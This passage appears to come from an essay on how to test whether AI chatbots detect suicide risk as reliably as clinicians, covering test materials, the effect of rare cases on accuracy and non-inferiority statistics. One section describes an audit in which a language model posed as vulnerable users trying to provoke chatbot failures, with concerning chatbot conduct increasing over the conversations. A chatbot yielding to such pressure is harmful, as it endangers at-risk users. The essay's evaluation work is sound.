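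In mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026), chief executive Grin Lord says that such signs are "obvious to human clinicians." They may be, but the announcement gives no results for clinicians asked to spot them. Clinicians also chose the signs, so colleagues with similar training would have an advantage over the models. Real users may hint at danger in ways that no clinician would think to script. mpathic discloses that it also works for several leading AI developers.

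Another option is to fix the facts but let the wording vary. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) gave 43 therapists and trainees a series of statements to rephrase in their own words, each introducing one known risk factor, such as a past attempt or hopelessness. They did this for up to five fictional clients, with the risk factors in a different order each time. As the risk factors accumulated, OLMo-2-32b, the only model tested, became less likely to invite the user to keep talking. The varied order makes it less likely that one statement late in the conversation caused the decline. But each participant scored the replies to their own messages, so the study couldn't measure whether another clinician would have given the same scores.

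A language model can play the user much more cheaply. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a model played 30 characters, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky. Each character talked to each of nine chatbots three times, 810 conversations in total, and other models scored the chatbots' conduct. Concerning behavior increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with the characters prone to mania or psychosis.

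Some of that increase may come from the design, because the simulated user was instructed to provoke a failure and stopped once it judged that it had succeeded. The audit is therefore useful for finding what a persistent user can get a chatbot to do, but it can't show how often ordinary users see such behavior. Because it scored the chatbots' conduct, it also doesn't measure how well they detect risk.

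The choice of model to play the user can also change the scores. When an OpenAI model replaced Anthropic's as both the user and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for concerning behavior rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a ten-point scale. That was still lower than any other chatbot's score in the main audit, but a shift of that size could easily change the result of a comparison with clinicians.

Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians rate how realistic the exchanges were. The clinicians thought 44% read as genuine and only 1% were clearly artificial, whereas opinions about the simulated users in VERA-MH were mixed. Such ratings show that a simulated user resembles the patients clinicians know, who have sought care, but they are weaker evidence that it resembles someone who confides only in a chatbot.

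*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes simulated patients who attend several sessions and may drop out or die by suicide. It found no significant difference between AI therapists and a booklet on either outcome. Running an experiment like this on real patients without safeguards would be unethical. But a simulated suicide is only a model's estimate of what a person would do, so it can't replace real outcomes in a test of prediction.

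Human role players allow a better comparison of chatbots with clinicians. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), 32 psychiatrists played patients in consultations with two versions of an AI system, and 15 other psychiatrists graded the transcripts. Neither group knew which version had conducted which consultation. Researchers could replace one version with a clinician who types into the same chat window. The players might recognize the clinician by typing speed, but delaying the chatbot's replies would make that harder.

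### Real conversations

Logs of real conversations contain the slang, evasions and changes of subject that writers of test cases have to invent, but nobody can ask the users follow-up questions.

Supportiv runs anonymous group chats for up to five people with similar problems, each with a trained moderator. An AI model scans the messages and alerts the moderator to possible suicidal ideation. The moderator then asks the person, "Do you want to kill yourself right now?" *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026) analyzed 169,181 of these chats from 2024. The AI flagged the ideation before the moderator did in 81.3% of active cases, in which the person said yes or could not confirm that they were safe, and in 77.5% of passive cases, in which the person talked about suicide but denied any intent.

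These figures measure speed, so a moderator who was slower than the software might still have noticed the risk a minute later. The AI can check every message at once, while the moderator has to run a conversation among several people and may come to rely on the alerts. The figures also cover only the cases that somebody identified, so they can't show how many the AI or the moderators would have missed on their own. The moderators had "sub-clinical" training, so the study doesn't compare AI with clinicians. All its authors were current or former Supportiv employees.

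The moderators' direct question is also valuable because it gives researchers the person's own answer, collected during the conversation, whereas a panel reading the transcript would have to guess. As with any self-report, the answer may be false.

In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues used 1,348 sessions from krisenchat, a German crisis chat service for young people. Three raters trained in the Columbia scale labeled each session as not suicidal, suicidal ideation, or a more advanced stage involving a method, an intention or an attempt. They settled disagreements by discussion. The classifier separated the categories well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.89.

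These sessions would be unsuitable for comparing the classifier with krisenchat's counselors because of how they were selected. The suicidal sessions came from those that counselors had already marked as suicidal. The researchers also checked 500 sessions from the control group and replaced any that showed suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm. This gave them clean examples for training, but it removed the cases that counselors might have missed, so the counselors would appear to have missed almost nobody in the remaining sessions.

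If a counselor asks about suicide in a crisis-line chat and the user says yes, a classifier reading the transcript only has to recognize the answer, while a chatbot in the counselor's place would also have to ask the question. High accuracy on these transcripts is therefore useful evidence that software can monitor counselors' chats, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot can detect risk in a conversation it conducts itself.

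Consent affects who appears in the data. Both services obtained consent through terms that allow research use, and an ethics board approved each study. A young person in crisis may not read such terms closely. Asking each user separately would make their agreement more meaningful, but people with the most to hide might refuse. krisenchat's researchers excluded anyone under 14 or of unknown age because of concerns about consent, so their results don't cover the youngest users.

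Both studies also left out very short conversations. Supportiv required at least three messages from the user, and the krisenchat team dropped sessions that were too brief to assess or that ended early. Some of the people who left after a message or two may have been in serious danger. A deployed system has to handle their conversations, even though nobody can label them with much confidence.

Protecting privacy can also limit what researchers learn. Supportiv doesn't collect names, and the krisenchat team removed identifying details from the transcripts. A mention of a school or a particular bridge might still identify someone, but deleting it could remove evidence of a plan.

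People may also write differently to a counselor or a group of strangers than to a chatbot. For a claim about chatbots, the best logs come from the product itself, such as the Ash conversations or the 200 segments that five experts labeled in the study of disputed cases.

### Risk that test cases tend to leave out

Many people at risk never mention suicide. If a test consists mostly of direct disclosures, clinicians and models may all score close to 100% and appear equally good, even if one group is much worse at recognizing hints. Researchers should therefore report results for direct and indirect disclosures separately.

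Services like Supportiv could provide realistic indirect cases. Researchers could take the messages people wrote before a moderator asked whether they wanted to die, and use the answers to establish which of them did. But moderators ask only after the AI or a person has noticed something. To include hints that both the AI and people missed, the service would also have to ask a random sample of other users.

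Risk can also emerge gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request may look harmless until someone reads it alongside earlier signs of distress, perhaps from another conversation. ChatGPT now uses "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests that spanned several conversations. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

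Few test conversations are long enough to reveal this kind of risk. Those in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues had at most ten exchanges, and most of DistressBench's multi-turn conversations have three. Rein and colleagues also released 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, but these are still far shorter than Sophie Rottenberg's log, which NPR reported was nearly 1,800 pages long. At two minutes a page, a clinician would need about 60 hours to read it.

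Clinicians can't read many histories of that length, so researchers may show them only the last conversation. If the system also has notes from earlier conversations, it will have an unfair advantage. Giving the clinicians the same notes would fix this, although both would still miss anything the notes left out. Researchers could find out how much those omissions matter by giving clinicians enough time to read a few complete histories.

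It is also hard to establish when a conversation became dangerous. Rein and colleagues had clinicians label individual turns for safety, but the clinicians agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa of about 0.03), and the team withdrew its measure of how replies changed from turn to turn. A test of early detection could avoid this problem by placing a specific fact, such as the purchase of tablets, at a known point in a scripted conversation.

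Some people tell a chatbot things they would not tell any clinician. Judd and colleagues note that users often give privacy and freedom from stigma as reasons for discussing their mental health with language models. Rottenberg wrote to ChatGPT for months, and her family learned of it only when a friend looked through her laptop after her death. A panel of clinicians given her log might well detect the danger at least as reliably as ChatGPT, but her own therapist never had the chance to read it.

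A chatbot can therefore be the only one in a position to notice a disclosure, even if it is no better than a clinician at reading one. This is a reason to expect more of chatbots, since there may be no clinician to catch what they miss. The chatbot might also be part of the reason nobody else hears the disclosure. Rottenberg's mother believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people. One case can't show how common this is. Researchers could learn more by having a chatbot and a clinician each ask the same volunteers about suicidal thoughts, in random order, and comparing what the volunteers disclose.

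### A defensible mix of materials

The main test of a chatbot said to detect risk as well as clinicians should be a live role play. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that medical chatbots must be shown to work in real-world triage, where clinicians still do better. Role plays aren't real-world use, but they let both sides ask questions without endangering anyone. Safety would be a weak reason to leave the questions out, because research that Judd and colleagues cite found that asking patients about suicide doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them.

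Each role player would get a written brief with the facts and rules for revealing them. For the message about the tablets, the brief might say the user has 40 tablets and intends to take them after the wedding. The player would admit this to anyone who asked directly about suicide, but would change the subject if asked only about mood. The player would have one text conversation with the chatbot and another with a clinician, in random order. Afterward, the chatbot and the clinician would each rate the user's risk on the same scale, and researchers would compare the ratings with the brief.

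This design rewards good questions, and nobody has to infer from a reply whether the chatbot noticed the danger. Clinicians shouldn't write all the briefs, or the test will contain only the signs that clinicians expect. People who once hid suicidal thoughts from a therapist could write some of them. The workload is manageable, since 100 briefs at half an hour per conversation would take the players 100 hours and the clinicians 50.

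Vignettes are better for testing one change at a time. Researchers can present the same facts as a plain statement, a hint and a joke, or ask for the answer in a different form, and see how much the results change. They can also use language models to simulate users in thousands of longer conversations and look for rare failures, which clinicians can then check. Researchers should not base the main claim about parity on either kind of material.

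The developer should also have clinicians read a random sample of real conversations from the product, without seeing what the software flagged. If real users hint much more than the role players did, the researchers should write new briefs and repeat the comparison. For a classifier that only scans text, real conversations should be the main test, because reading them is all the classifier does.

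Researchers should report the results for each kind of material separately, since an overall average would depend on how many cases of each kind they included. If a chatbot matches clinicians on vignettes but does worse than them in live role plays, its developer can claim only that it reads written cases as well as clinicians do.

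## How rare cases change the comparison

Very few conversations in a random sample of chatbot traffic involve a suicidal user. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For possible psychosis or mania, the figures were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. In the main Brightside comparison, 140 of the 340 patients (41%) had a suicide plan. A test set like that is called enriched because at-risk cases are far more common in it than in real use.

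Enriching a test set with at-risk cases saves clinicians from reading thousands of harmless conversations, but the results may not hold in real use. When few users are at risk, most alarms are false. Real cases may also be easier or harder to detect than those in the test, and people may become less willing to flag a case when they rarely see one.

### Why most alarms are false

Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value from the prevalence p, the sensitivity s and the specificity c. The detector correctly flags a share s of the at-risk users, who make up a share p of everyone. It wrongly flags a share 1 − c of the rest. The positive predictive value is the correct flags divided by all flags:

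positive predictive value = p·s ÷ [p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

If 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are at risk, a detector with the average Brightside clinician's sensitivity of 53% and specificity of 82% would correctly flag 795 of them and wrongly flag 179,730 other users. About 0.4% of its alarms, or one in 227, would be right. A much better detector, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, would flag 1,425 at-risk users and 9,985 others, so 12.5% of its alarms would be right.

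The table shows the share of alarms that are right at four levels of prevalence.

| Sensitivity and specificity | 50% at risk | 10% at risk | 1% at risk | 0.15% at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% and 82% | 75% | 25% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 95% and 99% | 99% | 91% | 49% | 12.5% |
| 95% and 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 59% |

Prevalence can't change which of two detectors has the more reliable alarms. The odds that a flagged user is at risk are the odds before the flag (here about 1 to 666) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, s ÷ (1 − c). That ratio is about 2.9 for the average Brightside clinician and 95 for the better detector at any prevalence.

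When cases are rarer, extra sensitivity brings more false alarms for each additional case found. In the Brightside sample, GPT-4 identified 13 more plans than the average clinician and raised 24 more false alarms, or about two for each extra plan. Among a million users, 0.15% of them at risk, the same differences in sensitivity and specificity would mean about 140 more at-risk users identified and about 120,000 more false alarms, or roughly 850 for each extra user. Two detectors that look about equally good in an enriched test can therefore create very different amounts of work in real use.

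Small test sets also can't measure specificity precisely enough. With a sensitivity of 95%, a detector needs a specificity of about 99.86% for half its alarms to be right at this prevalence. If it reads 200 safe conversations and raises no false alarms, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three. At that rate, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The detector would have to read about 2,100 safe conversations without a false alarm to show that at least half its alarms would be right.

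OpenAI's estimates face the same difficulty. If its counting system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers, and its announcement gives no error rate. The estimates also leave out users who are in danger but don't write about it. The 0.15% is reasonable as an illustration, but it isn't a firm measure of how many users are at risk.

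### When the mix of cases changes

The 0.4% figure is almost certainly too low for clinicians. It assumes they would wrongly flag 18% of ordinary chatbot users, as they did with Brightside patients. But everyone at Brightside had sought mental health care, while many chatbot users want a recipe or help with homework. Suppose only 2% of the million users write anything that sounds distressed, these include all 1,500 at risk, and clinicians correctly clear everyone else. Clinicians would then raise about 3,300 false alarms instead of 180,000, and 19% of their alarms would be correct.

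Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on who takes the test. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many conditions lie on a continuum, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people near the cutoff. They simulated two populations, in each of which 20% of people had the disease. In the first, everyone came from a single bell curve, with many people near the cutoff, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, and the figures were 98% and 99%. A test set that contrasts people with a suicide plan and people with no suicidal thoughts resembles the second population.

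Recalculating the predictive value for the real prevalence solves only part of the problem. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. In a study of hospital patients and healthy controls, the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, so at a prevalence of 10% the doctor would expect 78% of positive results to be right. In the general population, where mild and doubtful cases are more common, the test's sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%, so only half the positive results are right at the same prevalence.

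The accuracy of real medical tests varies with prevalence too. Across 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies, sensitivity or specificity differed by up to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence in the same review. The relationship was statistically significant in eight of the 23. Overall, specificity was lower where prevalence was higher, but sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. In one review of scans for blood clots in the lung, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, while specificity fell from 97% to 58%.

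A later analysis of 6,909 studies confirmed that specificity fell as prevalence rose, but also found that sensitivity increased. For example, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the quarter with the highest. The two analyses may disagree about sensitivity because the earlier one was too small to detect a modest trend. Only about 9% of the studies in the later analysis concerned neurology or psychiatry, so its averages are a poor guide to the size of the effect for suicide risk.

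Neither analysis shows that prevalence itself changes a test's accuracy. For example, a hospital clinic has a higher prevalence than a family doctor's office, but it also has sicker patients. Both analyses also excluded studies in which researchers fixed the number of cases in advance, as they usually do when building enriched test sets. If researchers draw the at-risk and safe conversations at random from the same traffic, enrichment alone won't change a classifier's expected sensitivity or specificity. Selecting conversations that are unusually clear or unusually hard can change both. OpenAI, for instance, tests its models on conversations likely to produce bad replies, and cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

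Changing the mix of cases can reverse a comparison between a system and clinicians. Suppose that a system catches 98% of plain statements of suicidal intent and 60% of hints, while clinicians catch 95% and 75%. If plain statements make up 90% of the at-risk cases, the system catches 94% overall and the clinicians 93%. If they make up half, the system catches 79% and the clinicians 85%. A test set made up mostly of plain statements would therefore show parity that disappears if hints are more common in real use.

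### Why people miss rare targets

The clearest clinical evidence comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Fifty showed a cancer, and the other 50 came from women with no sign of cancer for at least two more years. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing a test case during normal work. Each case went to one radiologist. These cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, so half the cases they read showed cancer.

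The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the enriched session. Of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, seven were found by all six readers in the session and each of the other eight by at least one reader, so all 15 were visible. False alarms were less common in normal work (20%) than in the session (27%), but the difference could be due to chance.

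The two readings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything. The researchers couldn't hold everything else constant, because radiologists would notice if half their patients suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory study at 1% prevalence would require radiologists to read thousands of normal mammograms.

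A stricter threshold in normal work may explain only part of the gap. Under the standard bell-curve model of a ROC curve, readers who find 70% of cancers with a 20% false alarm rate would find about 77% if they relaxed their threshold until false alarms reached 27%. In the session they found 88%. The rest of the gap may be due to readers concentrating harder on a short task, or to chance, since the study had only 50 cancers.

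Laboratory experiments give clearer evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare because their threshold for reporting one rises. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searching images. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Experts and novices did not reliably differ.

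The average shift may be smaller than Caruso and colleagues estimate, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. One exception to the pattern is *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which found no increase in misses for rare lesions, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Few of the pooled experiments tested a prevalence below 1%, but suicidal planning on ChatGPT is much rarer than that. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* studied such low rates using millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport security, and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

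Experts don't always respond to rarity the way other people do. In *Hip fracture or not?* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2023), medical staff judged sets of 50 X-rays in which either 80% or 20% showed a fracture. When fractures were rare, specialists who regularly diagnose them missed 24%, up from 20% when they were common. Novices, such as dentists and pediatricians, missed 25%, down from 28%. The specialists' threshold for reporting a fracture became stricter, while the novices' became looser. The difference between these shifts just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), but neither group's own shift did, and most of the X-rays differed between the two sets. The study gives a reason to test the clinicians who will serve as the baseline, but it's weak evidence that expertise reverses the effect.

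Feedback may affect how people respond to rare cases more than expertise does. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) had experts and novices look for cancerous cells in images of blood. When told after each image whether they were right, both groups became less willing to report cancerous cells as these became rarer. Without feedback, rarity had little or no effect. Earlier experiments found the reverse effect, in which people widened their idea of a target as clear examples disappeared. This happened most reliably when they got no feedback, didn't know how common the target was and had no clear definition of it.

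### Does this apply to reading conversations?

None of these experiments asked clinicians to read conversations for suicide risk, so applying the results to that task is an inference. A radiologist can overlook a small spot on a mammogram, but a clinician who reads a two-line message sees every word. Clinicians could still miss signs of risk in a long chat log, because they may skim it if they expect to find nothing. In both tasks, readers also have to decide how much suspicion is enough when a spot or sentence is ambiguous.

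Some evidence suggests that people also miss rare targets in text. In *Hacking The Human*, participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of the emails. But whether an email is an attack has a definite right answer, and whether a remark about feeling like a burden signals risk may not.

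*'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) found a shift in the opposite direction. The researchers asked 138 students whether each of 240 short descriptions of a person indicated mental illness. For one group, the share of clear cases stayed at a third. For the other, it fell gradually to about 4%, and those students became more likely to say that the remaining descriptions indicated illness. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, and the study excluded students of medicine and psychology. Still, of these experiments, this one is the closest to reading messages for risk, and it suggests that rarity could make readers flag more.

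Clinicians who review chat logs might shift either way. They seldom learn what happened to a user, which would weaken the usual effect. But they may know from experience that nearly all users are safe, and Lyu and colleagues note that this knowledge can make people stricter even without feedback. A fairly simple way to test this directly would be to mix the same 50 at-risk conversations with 50 safe ones for one group of clinicians and with 5,000 safe ones for another. If ten clinicians shared the larger set and spent two minutes on each conversation, each would need about 17 hours.

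### What an enriched baseline does to the comparison

If clinicians respond to rarity as the radiologists did, an enriched test overstates how many at-risk users they would catch in practice. A classifier with a fixed alarm threshold scores each conversation separately, so a thousand harmless ones don't make it less likely to flag the next case. Suppose it catches 80% of cases at any prevalence, while clinicians catch 88% in an enriched test and 70% in ordinary work, the same rates as the radiologists. The classifier would catch fewer cases than the clinicians in the test but more in practice.

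Although an enriched test can set too high a standard for a system's sensitivity, it can also set too low a standard for its specificity. Clinicians who flag more readily in the test also raise more false alarms than they would in ordinary work, so a system that matches their specificity in the test could still give a service more false alarms than they would.

A classifier can also inherit the human error. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on labels from people who had looked for fairly rare cancerous blood cells. The labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and the classifiers trained on them missed 24%. A fixed threshold keeps a classifier from becoming stricter during use, but it doesn't undo what it learned from overly strict labelers.

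The right prevalence for the test depends on which conversations the clinicians would review. If they would otherwise screen all the traffic, cases should be very rare. But if they review only what software has flagged, the prevalence they face is the software's positive predictive value. Among conversations flagged by the detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about one in eight would be a real case. A test set with that prevalence needs only 1,600 conversations to include 200 real cases, and all 1,600 should be conversations that the software would flag.

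### Ways to correct for rarity

A random sample of real traffic gets both the prevalence and the mix of cases right, but it must be very large when cases are rare. With 200 at-risk users, an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. At a prevalence of 0.15%, finding 200 such users would take a random sample of about 133,000 users (200 ÷ 0.0015). Even at two minutes per user, reviewing them would take one clinician more than 4,400 hours, or over two years of full-time work. The sample could be smaller for a mental health chatbot such as Ash, where clinicians found suicidal or self-injury content in 1% of randomly chosen conversations. At that rate, finding 200 cases would take about 20,000 conversations.

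Mistakes in the reference standard also distort results far more when cases are rare. In the earlier example, where prevalence was 10%, a system that caught 90% of at-risk users appeared to catch 59% because the reference wrongly labeled 5% of safe users as at risk. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the same system would appear to catch 7%, since nearly all the users labeled at risk would be safe. Clinicians would probably mislabel far fewer than 5% of ordinary users, but even one mistake per thousand would add 133 false cases to the 200 real ones. A second clinician should therefore check every positive label.

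More labelers won't necessarily catch the cases the first one missed. Epping and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the blood cells they saw were cancerous. On average, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person is more likely than not to miss a case, a majority usually will too. Rarity can therefore make a panel's consensus less accurate as well as lower kappa.

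Researchers can do less work by testing on an enriched set and then reweighting the results to match the real prevalence and mix of cases. In the example of plain statements and hints, they would measure sensitivity separately for each kind and weight the two results by how common each is in real traffic. They can also have clinicians read most of the conversations that a classifier scores highly and a random sample of the rest, then weight each sampled conversation to account for those nobody read.

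Those weights can become very large. Of the million users in the first example, the better detector leaves 988,590 unflagged, including 75 at risk. If clinicians read 10,000 of the unflagged users' conversations, they will most likely find one miss or none. Finding none would put the detector's estimated sensitivity at 100%, while finding one, which would count as 99 users, would put it at about 94%. Reading more of the conversations just below the alarm threshold would help, because misses are probably more common there. But if the clinicians flagged more readily because half the test cases were real, reweighting can't correct for that.

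Comparing whole ROC curves avoids the problem if rarity mainly changes people's thresholds. Each clinician rates every case from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no, and researchers draw a curve from the ratings. Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study of radiologists in which prevalence did not change the area under the curve, and the pooled results from Caruso and colleagues also support this approach. However, the curve shows only how well clinicians can tell risk from safety, not which threshold they would use at work. Most of the area also comes from false alarm rates that are too high for any large service. A 10% rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms among a million users. Researchers should therefore compare the curves at false alarm rates of about 1% or less, which requires thousands of safe conversations.

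Ratings also let researchers correct an overly strict threshold afterward. Epping and colleagues did this with labelers on a medical app, who estimated the probability p that each cell was cancerous. The team converted p into a corrected probability f:

ln[f ÷ (1 − f)] = α·ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] + β

Here β moves all the estimates up or down and α makes them more or less extreme. The team set both using cells with known answers. After their estimates were corrected, individuals still missed about 60% of the cancerous cells. When the team averaged nine people's corrected estimates and then corrected the average, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. This method could improve a panel's labels, but it would be an unfair baseline if clinicians will work alone and answer yes or no.

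The best way to measure how clinicians perform in ordinary work is to hide known cases in it, as Evans and colleagues did. They suggest that hospitals could do this routinely to check quality. To add 200 at-risk conversations without raising prevalence above 1%, a service would have to mix them into about 23,000 ordinary ones. Researchers could then run the classifier on the same 200 and compare its sensitivity directly with the clinicians'. The added conversations must look real, or the clinicians will recognize them.

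Some organizations add known cases to improve detection as well as measure it. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into real luggage scans and tells the screener afterward. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method with students searching for a letter among other letters. Adding frequent known targets with feedback reduced misses, but mainly for targets that resembled the added ones. If a service added only plain statements of suicidal intent, its reviewers might get no better at noticing hints.

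More detection can also mean more false alarms. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, the share of unlabeled cells that were cancerous stayed at 20%, but the team varied how common cancer was among the labeled cells used to give people feedback. Raising that share from 20% to 50% reduced misses among the unlabeled cells but increased false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the same trade-off for bursts of frequent targets, which were the only remedy that improved detection among several tested in an earlier set of experiments.

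A service therefore can't use the same added cases both to measure reviewers' ordinary performance and to improve it. To measure it, the service should add cases rarely and give no feedback that could change how reviewers work. To improve it, the service should add more cases and tell reviewers the answers, then measure the new baseline separately. Either way, it has to stop an added conversation from triggering a real emergency response. Evans and colleagues took a similar precaution by telling radiologists that a case was part of the study only when they tried to file an abnormal report.

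## Testing statistically whether a system matches clinicians

Suppose clinicians catch 16 of 20 at-risk users, and a system tested on 20 others catches 12. The system's sensitivity is 20 percentage points lower, but a standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.17, so the researchers could truthfully report "no significant difference". The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 48 points worse to 8 points better, so the system could be far worse than the clinicians or slightly better. A small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two detectors, so accepting that result as proof of a match would give developers a reason to test fewer cases.

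This mistake may have reached the medical literature. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review of 20 studies, includes one in which the AI caught 53 of 56 cases of disease and the radiologist caught all 56. The AI also raised 148 false alarms among 702 healthy cases, compared with the radiologist's 90, an 8-point gap in specificity that is too large to be chance. The review lists the result as "Noninferior (P=.10)" on a DeLong test, which normally checks whether the areas under two ROC curves differ. If the researchers used it that way, they only failed to find a difference in area, which doesn't show that the AI was noninferior.

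### The non-inferiority test

In a non-inferiority test, researchers start from the assumption that the system is unacceptably worse than clinicians, and they claim parity only if the data rule this out. With a parity margin of δ, the hypotheses for sensitivity are:

null hypothesis: system's sensitivity ≤ clinicians' sensitivity − δ

alternative: system's sensitivity > clinicians' sensitivity − δ

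Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the system's sensitivity minus the clinicians'. The system passes if the whole interval lies above −δ. A system whose true shortfall equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* applied this rule to ECGs read by both clinicians and software, with a margin of 5 percentage points. The system that caught 12 of 20 would fail at any sensible margin, because its interval extends to −48 percentage points.

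*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's software with the first human reader on 115,973 British mammograms, using 39 months of follow-up to establish who had cancer. The software caught 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the other women, compared with 95.2% for the reader. The test allowed the software to score up to 5 percentage points below the reader, and it passed on both measures. Its sensitivity was also significantly higher than the reader's.

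A system can pass without being as good as clinicians. In a sample that large, a specificity gap of 0.9 points is not due to chance, and it amounts to about 900 extra false alarms per 100,000 women without cancer. A system can also fail because there is too little data to rule out that it is worse. Among women from one band of neighborhood deprivation, the software's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's, but it failed because there were so few cancers that the interval ran from −10 to +24 points. A whole trial can fail in the same way. *Artificial intelligence-augmented decision-making failed to show non-inferiority compared to clinician judgment alone* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarizes a trial on referrals for coronary angiography that missed its margin even though other measures showed no significant difference.

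Specificity needs a separate test from sensitivity, because a developer can raise either one by lowering the other. The review of point-of-care imaging lists an AI as superior to ten radiologists because it caught 87% of cases and they caught 76%. But the AI's specificity was 70% and the radiologists' was 82%, so a lower alarm threshold could account for much of the gain. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, a trial protocol, avoids this problem by counting the software as successful only if sensitivity improves and specificity passes a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin.

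Requiring a system to pass two tests makes an adequate system more likely to fail by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only a 64% chance of passing both. To raise that to 80%, researchers need enough additional cases to give it about a 90% chance of passing each test.

A margin that seems reasonable for sensitivity can be much too loose for specificity. The first readers in the mammogram study wrongly flagged 4.8% of women without cancer, so software that wrongly flagged twice as many could still have been within a 5-point margin. Among a million chatbot users, nearly all of them safe, that margin would allow about 50,000 extra false alarms. If clinicians wrongly flag 1% of safe users, even a half-point margin allows 50% more false alarms.

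A careless study can also make it easier for a system to pass. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial unable to tell an effective drug from a useless one will probably fail to show that a new drug is better, but may well appear to show that it is no worse. In a test of risk detection, using only very plain statements or bad labels would have this effect. In the earlier example of an imperfect reference standard, true sensitivities of 90% and 80% appeared as 59% and 53%. A detector that was actually 10 points worse would therefore seem only about 6 points worse, and in a large study it could pass with an 8-point margin.

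If clinicians consulted the software during the test, their results would also look more like the software's. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly claiming non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

European drug regulators suggest adding a placebo group where possible, to check that the trial can detect a difference. The equivalent here would be a deliberately crude detector, such as a keyword search. If the keyword search also passes, either the test is too easy or noisy, or the clinicians are not much better than it.

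### How to justify a parity margin

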